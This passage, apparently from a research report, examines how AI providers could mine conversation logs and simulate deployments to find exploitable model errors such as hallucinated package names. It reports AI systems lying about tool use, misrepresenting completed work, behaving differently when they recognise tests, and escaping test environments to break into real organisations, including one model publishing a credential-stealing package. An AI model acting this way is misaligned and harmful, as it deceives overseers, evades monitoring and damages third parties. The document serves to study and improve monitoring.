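The "null" option is important because, as Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns, Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question demands one, and the results then overstate how often things go wrong. A search for exploitable errors would also need to record the exact name or string, whether it came from the user or the model, and whether an agent acted on it. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), which also describes failures before grouping them, cautions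 that a model's explanation may be plausible but wrong, so the analyst should keep the original passage as well.

Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024, is the best-documented system for the grouping step. It works as follows:

1. Clio extracts attributes, which Anthropic calls facets, from each conversation. A program counts the turns, for example, while Claude writes a sentence on what the user wanted.
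2. Another model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Clio may use thousands of clusters.
4. Claude reads a sample of the sentences from each cluster and writes a title and summary. To protect privacy, Clio normally drops clusters that contain too few people or conversations.
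5. Claude arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down.

Clio's cluster labels leave out much of a conversation's detail. In one of Anthropic's examples from WildChat, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio put the conversation in a cluster about technical guidance on language models, within a top category about explaining concepts and solving problems across diverse fields. If the answer had recommended a nonexistent package, these labels would not have shown it, because the facet described only the user's request. To find such errors, an analyst would have to add a facet that describes them.

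Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. The team chose 20 broad categories, and Claude generated narrower topics, opening messages and replies in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the resulting 19,476 conversations without seeing the categories, and afterwards assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It placed 94% correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, it placed 84% correctly. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness and partly to overlapping categories.

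Staff also checked Clio's work on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. The summaries' main fault was leaving out some requests from long conversations on several topics. Long coding sessions often cover several topics, and a failed installation may be a minor detail in them.

These figures don't show that Clio can find model errors. According to Anthropic's 2026 appendix, the tests covered only conversation topics, and nobody validated questions about the model's behavior.

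### Using clusters to check other detectors

Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers, the programs that flag users who break its rules. Claude scored 500,000 real conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Anthropic then compared each cluster's average score with how often the classifiers had flagged conversations in it. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed were useful for finding classifier mistakes.

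Some clusters had high flag rates but low scores, which suggested false positives. They included users' requests for help with their own résumés, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Other clusters had high scores but low flag rates. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

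This is abuse monitoring, but the same comparison could help find model errors. An analyst could look for clusters where install commands often fail but the grader reports no problem. A mistake that both detectors miss would still go undetected, as in Anthropic's study.

### What has followed Clio

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. By then, the company had let three outside groups each study roughly 250,000 real conversations. Stanford researchers looked at how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford group at how people feel while using it, and the evaluation organisation METR at how much time coding agents save. None searched for exploitable errors, but the Stanford group found that friction between users and Claude is common and often productive. This is another reason not to treat every user objection as a sign of error.

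The pilot also showed that such a tool's results are sensitive to how a question is worded. According to Anthropic, a poorly phrased question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and the mistake is hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the prompt was badly phrased.

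In its appendix, Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions from a cluster's size. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in wording can split one topic among several clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using open-ended clusters only to see what each category contains.

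A newer Anthropic study of Claude's coding agent checked such labels against automatic usage records. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes in those records. Someone mining logs for errors could check a label such as "the agent ran the install command" in the same way.

### From a million conversations to a ranked list

Hallucinated package names are easier to group than topics, because an analyst can count identical strings after allowing for differences in spelling that the registry ignores, such as hyphens and underscores on PyPI. The following example uses invented numbers throughout. A provider samples one million coding conversations and narrows them down like this:

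| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Collect every package name in the model's answers | 60,000 names |
| Remove file paths, built-in modules and import names of real packages | 45,000 names |
| Keep names that did not exist when the model answered | 4,000 names |
| Remove names that the user or the user's files introduced | 2,500 names |
| Keep names that at least 20 accounts received | 80 names |
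| Keep names that an outsider could register or has registered | 50 names |

No model has to judge whether an answer was good. The slowest step would be looking up 45,000 names, which would take 12.5 hours at one request per second.

Four of the names show how the number of accounts and the other criteria affect the ranking:

| Name | Conversations | Accounts | Accounts whose agent ran the install command | Can an outsider register it? | Result |
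|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Dropped, too few accounts |
| B | 520 | 480 | 200 | No, the registry blocks it | Dropped, no outsider can use it |
| C | 310 | 290 | 12 | Yes | Second |
| D | 140 | 133 | 95 | Yes | First |

The name that appeared in the most conversations drops out of the ranking, and the one that appeared in the fewest ranks first. If the sample were 1% of a month's traffic, agents on about 9,500 accounts would try to install D that month. The order of C and D is less certain, because people on some of the 290 accounts that received C may have installed it by copying it into their own terminals, which the log doesn't show.

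Package names registered after the model's answer should go to the top of the list regardless of these counts, since an attacker may already be using them. The analyst can find these names from the packages' creation dates, as Churilov did, and should then inspect the packages.

An analyst could compare package errors with other errors by multiplying the number of accounts that acted on an error by the likely damage to each, and setting the result to zero if no outsider could exploit it. The damage estimate would be rough, but it would still put a malicious package, which can read a developer's passwords, well above a link to a fake page that few people trust.

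### Why bad advice is harder to mine

Suppose a model often tells programmers with connection problems to turn off the certificate check, which confirms that a program has reached the genuine server. The program then works, so the user is satisfied and no command fails. But an attacker who can intercept the connection could later pose as the server.

The analyst has no registry to consult in this case. Turning off the check may be harmless on a developer's own test machine and dangerous in a payment system, and the conversation may not show which one the code is for. A grader has to guess, and any false alarms are included in the count. The model may also word the advice in many ways and bury it in a longer answer, so k-means could scatter it across clusters about databases, web pages and email. The ranking depends on how many users received the same error, and the analyst then can't estimate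 that number with much confidence.

A text search can help find some recurring errors. In Python's most popular library for web requests, code usually turns off the certificate check with "verify=False". Searching for that setting takes little compute and can find and count every use, so a grader would only have to judge whether each one was appropriate. The same method works for placeholder keys and repeated passwords, since they are fixed strings. It doesn't work for advice that has no typical wording, such as a wrong answer to someone who asks whether a call from their bank is genuine.

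## Can old conversations reveal the errors of an unreleased model?

A provider can look for a new model's errors before release by giving it the openings of old conversations and examining its answers, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Searching logs can reveal an error only after users have encountered it. The method's main results are based on real ChatGPT logs, but no user received the simulated answers.

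### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehavior that aren't yet on OpenAI's list.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grader's instructions for each one, and measures how often each occurs.
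5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

The new model X continues conversations from the old model Y, and a grader measures how often the simulated answers show a category of misbehavior c. This rate, r_c(X→Y), is a forecast of r_c(X), the rate in real conversations with X. If the grader finds 20 cases per 100,000 simulated answers and later 30 per 100,000 real ones, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

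### How good the forecasts were

The study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of its 1.3 million conversations come from GPT-5.4. OpenAI tracked 11 categories of forbidden content, such as hate speech, and nine categories of misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool returned.

None of the 20 categories covers an honest mistake. "Fabricated facts", for example, counts only answers that present something as true when the model's reasoning indicates otherwise. It would not count a nonexistent package that the model treats as real. The results therefore show how well the method predicts rates of misbehavior, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would find exploitable errors.

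OpenAI first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behavior would become more or less common. It compared the simulation with its usual test set, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual test set in 7 of 13 (54%).

The gap depends heavily on one rare category, extremism, which accounted for three of the test set's six misses. The test set's extremism prompts produced no failures from any model, so they gave no direction of change. Without extremism, the old conversations would score 9 of 10 and the test set 7 of 10.

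OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2 did about as well. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but had no overall advantage. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Its better record where rates changed is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

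The table gives six of the categories, with rates per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
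| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the simple forecast missed entirely. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have done slightly better overall than the simple forecast.

These GPT-5.4 forecasts are not quite pre-release predictions. OpenAI registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model came out, then improved its software and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team later found that it had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The mistake had favoured the simulation, and the published figures correct it.

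### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This was the most common misaligned behavior OpenAI measured in any of the four releases. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across those releases.

After GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI had it continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5, and established that this audit would have found the error before release. This matters for log mining because the old conversations only needed to contain the sort of request that led the new model to make the error, not the error itself. This is a single success with a common behavior that OpenAI already knew about, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence.

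OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would show the same behavior in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

To find the cause, OpenAI split the error into two parts. It had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations and compared the resulting rate, r(5.4→5.4), with the real rate, r(5.4). The model and the conversations are the same in both, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulated environment. OpenAI then compared r(5.4→5.2) with r(5.4→5.4), which differ only in the source of the conversations.

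Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated the answers with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. The explanation is plausible for a behavior that depends on how the model uses a browser. It also suggests that a provider should run a new model on its production software before trusting a low rate.

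OpenAI now uses the method for releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, says that the simulated answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, contained no calculator hacking and no new kind of misaligned behavior. To test the simulation, OpenAI again had an older model, GPT-5.5, continue its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, and several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance.

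However, OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. GPT-5.4 is therefore the main test of forecasts that OpenAI finalized before seeing the real rates.

### The search for new kinds of misbehavior

OpenAI also registered a prediction that its list had not missed any kind of misaligned behavior that would appear in at least roughly 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT answers, or one in 35,000. The audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none.

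This agrees with the hypothesis but is weaker evidence than it sounds. The threshold is valid only if the audit catches every new kind of behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample, and the main evidence that it does is the retrospective calculator hacking result. The audit was also meant to find misalignment, so it could have missed a hallucinated package name that came up hundreds of times. And a rare behavior can still affect many people. At a hypothetical 100 million answers a day, a behavior just below the threshold would occur about 2,900 times daily.

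### Simulating agents

Simulating an agent is harder because its next step depends on what its tools return. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Instead, another model writes the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the coding agent Codex. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. The model could run commands in the copy of the code and report the actual results. A judge model then compared the real and simulated versions of a session and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time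 when it had all of them. An error rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the two versions apart.

In a search for hallucinated packages, letting the simulating model look names up in the real registry would prevent it from simulating a successful install of a package that doesn't exist. After a false success, the agent would carry on and the log would contain no error message.

OpenAI has some evidence that the results carry over to real agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that users would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real sessions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks for the next major model. The monitor flagged 34 actions by Astra that users would strongly object to, or 0.063% of tasks, and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

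These rates would be too low if the models recognised the simulation as a test and behaved better. For chat, the simulation mostly avoids this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all traditional tests.

The Astra results are less reassuring. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those came from several models, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

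In the forum discussion of the announcement by Williams and colleagues, one commenter says that tool errors and unexpected file changes can trigger such reasoning in both real and simulated sessions. A failed installation is a tool error, so an agent might become more careful just after trying to install a nonexistent package, when an analyst would most want to see its normal behavior.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

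Researchers without private logs can use public conversations instead. OpenAI tested this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, replacing the last answer in each with one from a newer model. It then compared the resulting error rates with those in its own logs, a check that outsiders could not have run. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

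*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that conversations from WildChat elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. These public conversations took place long before the model existed, so an outsider could have found the behavior without private logs.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A search for hallucinated packages would not need the reasoning, because the package name is in the answer and anyone can look it up.

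WildChat is much less useful for agents. The errors for the six categories most connected with agents were about 37 times as large as those for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Ordinary coding questions may still transfer well, but WildChat largely lacks long sessions in which an agent installs packages.

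Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies through their public interfaces. This amounts to probing the models with realistic prompts, which an attacker can also do. But an attacker normally has to wait for a model's release, while a provider can start earlier or let an outside evaluator do so.

### Traces of the old model

Replacing the last answer leaves the old model's earlier answers in the conversation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, show that this can distort a measurement. They took users' conversations with six models, removed up to nine messages from the end, and had another model write replacements. That model then judged whether each conversation came from a test or from real use.

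The identity of the original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance in these judgements, however many messages they replaced. In another experiment, they kept only the user's first message and had the judging model answer it. The share of variance explained by the original model fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, which suggests that most of its influence came from its own writing rather than from what users asked.

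Li and colleagues measured judgements about whether a conversation was a test, not rates of error, so their percentages don't measure how far off a forecast would be. OpenAI's comparison of r(5.4→5.2) with r(5.4→5.4) is more relevant, and the two differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same company and probably write alike. The objection is stronger when WildChat, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the earlier answers, is used to test another company's model.

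If the old model recommended a nonexistent package and the user then asked how to configure it, the new model might repeat the name, and the analyst would count an inherited error as a new one. The analyst could prevent this by ignoring package names that already appear in the opening. Using only users' first messages would also work, but it would leave out the long coding sessions where installations are most common.

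### What the method offers against attackers

The main benefit to the provider is extra time, because outsiders normally can't probe a model before its release. A provider could run the new model on a million old coding questions and look up every package name in its answers. It could then deal with the dangerous names before any user saw one.

It would have to choose coding questions deliberately, though. If a tenth of a random sample of 200,000 ChatGPT conversations concerned code, a typical name that all five models invented would appear in the sample only two or three times, at the rate Churilov measured with artificial prompts. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

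The head start is also smaller for names that many models invent, because attackers can learn those names from models that are already public. The provider gains most from finding names that only the new model invents.

Old conversations can't contain questions about packages that came out later, or requests that make sense only with a new feature. Recent packages are a particular concern because both large studies of hallucinated names found more such names for recent topics. Williams and colleagues recommend using the newest conversations available, mainly because rates of misbehavior drift even while the same model is deployed.

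The method is weakest at finding errors that attackers trigger, because old conversations contain only the attacks somebody has already tried. If a customer once talked the old model into an improper refund, the provider can replay that conversation with the new model. But the replay produces only one answer, and a real customer who was refused could try a different argument. OpenAI still relies on red teaming for such attacks, where the tester can change tactics after each answer.

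## What do AI companies monitor now, and why?

AI companies automatically check much of what passes through their models, but most of these checks are meant to catch abusive users rather than the models' own mistakes. The public evidence comes mainly from what companies tell customers about how they handle real traffic. It usually covers the purpose of the checks but rarely includes how much they catch.

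### From a suspicious message to a ban

Abuse monitoring usually starts with a classifier that scans each exchange. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that real-time classifiers check the inputs and outputs of its generally released models and block prohibited hacking work, such as writing malware.

The next layer of monitoring looks for patterns across an account. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan requests from developers who use Gemini for hate speech, harassment, and sexual or dangerous content. Staff then investigate projects with repeated suspicious activity. Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and others, uses algorithms to detect signs of repeated abuse and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers. By default, a language model reviews the sample, and employees review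 it where necessary. Some customers can opt out of human review, although Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

The last layer is action against the customer. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, a page of customer documentation, says employees may assess flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. Google may suspend or end the customer's access if the behavior continues or the abuse is severe. OpenAI's usage policies also allow action against a user's account.

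Companies publish some of their cases in threat reports. Anthropic's November 2025 report describes an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic judged the operators to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had told Claude that they worked for a security firm, and had split their attacks on about 30 organisations into small tasks that looked harmless. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to notice the suspicious use in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities.

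The same report mentions that Claude sometimes invented results, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. Anthropic treats this as an obstacle for the attackers. A model that invents login details may also invent package names when helping a programmer, but investigating that is outside the purpose of a threat report.

### Why an honest user's wrong answer raises no alarm

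None of these layers reacts when a programmer asks an innocent question and the model replies with a command to install "huggingface-cli". The classifier has nothing to block, and nobody selects the account for review.

Adding a check for nonexistent packages would not be enough to fix this, because the records kept for abuse monitoring are often incomplete or restricted to that purpose:

| Service | What the company may record | Stated purpose |
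|---|---|---|
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts, after a classifier detects suspicious activity | Deciding whether the customer broke the rules |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google Cloud | Prompts and answers | Safe use of the model and compliance with the customer's agreement |
| Claude Mythos and Fable, and GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers | Monitoring for abuse |
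| OpenAI's and other models sold directly by Microsoft | A sample of prompts and answers, after signs of abuse | Finding breaches of the code of conduct |

In the first row, Google Cloud mentions logging only prompts. A hallucinated name appears in the model's answer, so a log of prompts would miss it unless a later prompt included the earlier conversation, as prompts from chat software often do. Logging also starts only after something suspicious happens, which excludes nearly all the programmers who received a bad install command.

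The third row has the fullest record, but Google says that record's "sole purpose" is abuse monitoring. Searching it for the model's own mistakes seems to go beyond that. The looser wording for Gemini 4 Argon might allow such a search, since a package that steals passwords arguably makes the model unsafe to use. Google also creates "anonymized shingles" from this model's logs. Shingles are normally short, overlapping pieces of text used to find the same wording in different places. They could in principle be used to find a package name that recurs across conversations, but Google describes using them only to analyse usage patterns for safety and compliance.

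Google's rules also show which risks get the most attention. Google designates the models in the third row as "Advanced AI" and gives them what it calls more rigorous abuse monitoring. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models fall under these rules only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. This approach makes sense for catching customers who misuse a powerful hacking tool, but the models most likely to help a criminal are not necessarily the ones that invent the most nonexistent software packages.

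Microsoft's system keeps each customer's flagged records separate, and reviewers retrieve individual items by request number after a manager approves access. This protects customers' privacy but makes it hard for a reviewer to count how many customers received the same nonexistent package name.

The company that made the model may not see the conversations. Microsoft says customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI, so OpenAI can't search them for errors. Anthropic requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud to share their prompts and answers with it, but again for abuse monitoring.

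### The checks that do look for model errors

OpenAI searches for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's sentiment worsens, the clearest example of a company looking for cases where its model fails an innocent user. Sheahan explicitly separates misbehavior by the model from misuse by a person, and wants the findings to direct safety research, reveal gaps in the Model Spec and prompt escalation where appropriate.

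Sheahan writes that AI judges review problems "as they occur across millions of conversations", which sounds ongoing. However, she presents the work as a simple approach and gives no schedule, so it is unclear whether OpenAI runs it routinely. OpenAI also compares its forecasts with real conversations after a release. This is another partial exception, but it covers a fixed list of misbehavior that leaves out honest mistakes.

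OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a live check on agents that customers build with some of its models. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions to see whether the agent has understood the user's instructions when the consequences could be serious, such as when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor can stop a conversation, and developers can choose to receive alerts. OpenAI says a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed, which makes the system quite different from abuse monitoring.

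The monitor would still probably miss a hallucinated package. An agent that tries to install a charting library it needs is following its instructions, even if the package name is invented. The package's malicious script then runs on the user's machine, outside the reasoning and actions that the monitor reads. The monitor also works after the fact, so the installation could finish before a flag appeared. It doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for developers.

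The flags could still be useful for log mining. If agents belonging to 50 customers were flagged after installing the same package, someone who compared the flags would notice the pattern. OpenAI describes alerts about individual conversations and tells developers to investigate them in their own records, but doesn't mention comparing alerts to find errors that recur across customers.

Anthropic has a comparable safeguard in Claude Code, where classifiers can block dangerous actions when the agent works without asking for approval. Such a classifier could stop an agent from installing a suspicious package, but detecting that a model keeps suggesting that package is a different task.

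### Project Lily and the people who rate answers

People also read conversations to judge the quality of the answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents and real prompts to show how OpenAI does this. The company is hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

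The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before the contractors receive a conversation, but said that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. One person who works with the prompts doubted that ChatGPT users know people are reading their chats.

This review is separate from abuse monitoring because the contractors judge the model rather than the user. They may well notice a factual error but are poorly placed to find an exploitable one. An invented package name, for example, looks normal unless the reader checks the registry, and each contractor sees only a small part of the traffic.

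As a rough calculation, suppose 300 contractors each read 50 conversations a day, and each conversation contains one answer to a coding question. At the rate Churilov measured with artificial prompts, a typical package name that all five models invented would appear about twice a day, probably to two different contractors. If only a tenth of the conversations concerned code, it would appear about once every five days. Each contractor might give the answer a low rating, and training might make the error less common, without anyone learning that unrelated users were receiving the same name. A simple program that collected package names from the rated answers could detect the repetition.

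### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

In 2026 several companies discovered that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. In response, Anthropic ran a large-scale search of its old testing and training records. The search shows what a provider can do once it knows what to look for, but it did not cover customers' conversations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents the next day.

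The earliest of these dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. None of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the activity. Anthropic later said that it had monitored some high-risk tests, but had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering records for an outside review by METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January.

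Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including ones from red teaming, tests unrelated to hacking, and training. It worked in two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases is a useful but limited check on the search, because its designers already knew what those cases looked like.

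A provider could search its deployment logs for hallucinated packages on a similar scale. But the missed runs show that a search can fail when selecting which records to include, no matter how good the later review is.

One of the incidents closely resembles slopsquatting. In a test set in a fictional company, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for new employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude registered the name on the real PyPI and published a malicious package, which was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The package stole login details from one of them, a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used those details to get into the company's database.

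The package name came from the exercise, not from a model's hallucination, so the case isn't evidence of how often models invent names. But it does show that a package published under an unclaimed name can quickly reach real machines, and that downloads by security scanners aren't always harmless.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A grader that searches deployment logs could make a similar mistake if a model confidently explains what a nonexistent package does.

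### What Google, Meta and OpenAI did

Google and Meta don't appear to have described a comparable search. Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026 during tests run by Irregular, the security firm that also ran the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular notified the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google said it had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, but its published statement doesn't mention a search for further cases.

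Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google had not disclosed the incidents earlier because it thought "the model acted appropriately", since Gemini took no information and stopped once it detected that it was in the wrong systems. That description is generous, given that Gemini had guessed passwords until one worked. A company that doesn't count such behavior as a failure might not look for more cases of it.

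Meta told Fortune (2026) in August that it was investigating its own incident and would publish a full retrospective. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that month, noting that the company had shared preliminary findings and was still investigating. Meta doesn't appear to have published the retrospective since.

OpenAI has promised to report misbehavior by its models more systematically. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says that on September 16 the company published six cases from training and testing, including models that concealed mistakes or fabricated data. The framework it announced applies when a model acts without permission, tries to escape oversight or works with other AI systems without approval. These categories don't include honest errors, such as recommending a software package that doesn't exist.

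### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duty to monitor AI systems after release. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, and use it to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. These include accuracy and resistance to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves. If a certain phrase in a job application reliably made a hiring system misjudge it, the provider would struggle to argue that the monitoring duty didn't cover the error.

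But the Act doesn't tell providers to search their logs for such errors, and the data may come from other sources. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education. It doesn't normally cover general chatbots or coding assistants, which is where hallucinated packages appear. The duties also aren't in force yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses like hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

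Separate duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed but Meta has refused to. The code calls for monitoring after release and suggests methods such as user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of logs.

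A company could use those methods to find exploitable errors, but the code focuses mainly on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large-scale manipulation and help with serious cyberattacks. The cyberattack category is the closest to exploitable errors, but it covers models that make an attacker more capable, whereas in slopsquatting the model misleads the victim.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower focus. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Most slopsquatting attacks would fall far below that threshold. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them, but the deadline itself gives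 developers no reason to look for incidents because it starts at discovery.

None of these rules requires a company to search for exploitable errors, and no company appears to have publicly described doing so routinely. OpenAI has come closest with its search for worsening sentiment, but its published account doesn't include checking whether an outsider could exploit an error. Some companies may run such searches privately and would have good reason not to publish a list of names that attackers could register. They could still describe the method and report how many errors they found. Anthropic did much the same for its search of 481 million transcripts, while keeping most of the incident transcripts private to protect the organisations involved.

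## Which conversations may a company keep and search?

A provider can search only the conversations it has stored, and it may not be allowed to search all of those for its model's mistakes. The evidence comes from companies' terms and announcements and from press reports. These sources describe what companies may do with each kind of traffic, but not how much traffic falls under each rule.

### What each kind of customer leaves behind

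Consumer chats are the easiest for a company to access. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company already retains what people on its Free, Pro and Max plans send and receive, including in Claude Code. When Anthropic revised its consumer terms in August 2025, it set the retention period at five years for people who let it train on their chats and 30 days for everyone else. OpenAI's rule at the time was to delete temporary chats within 30 days.

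OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* lists opting out of training among users' rights. Opting out doesn't stop a company from storing a chat, but it can exclude the chat from searches. Sheahan's search for worsening sentiment, for example, left out users whose settings didn't allow it.

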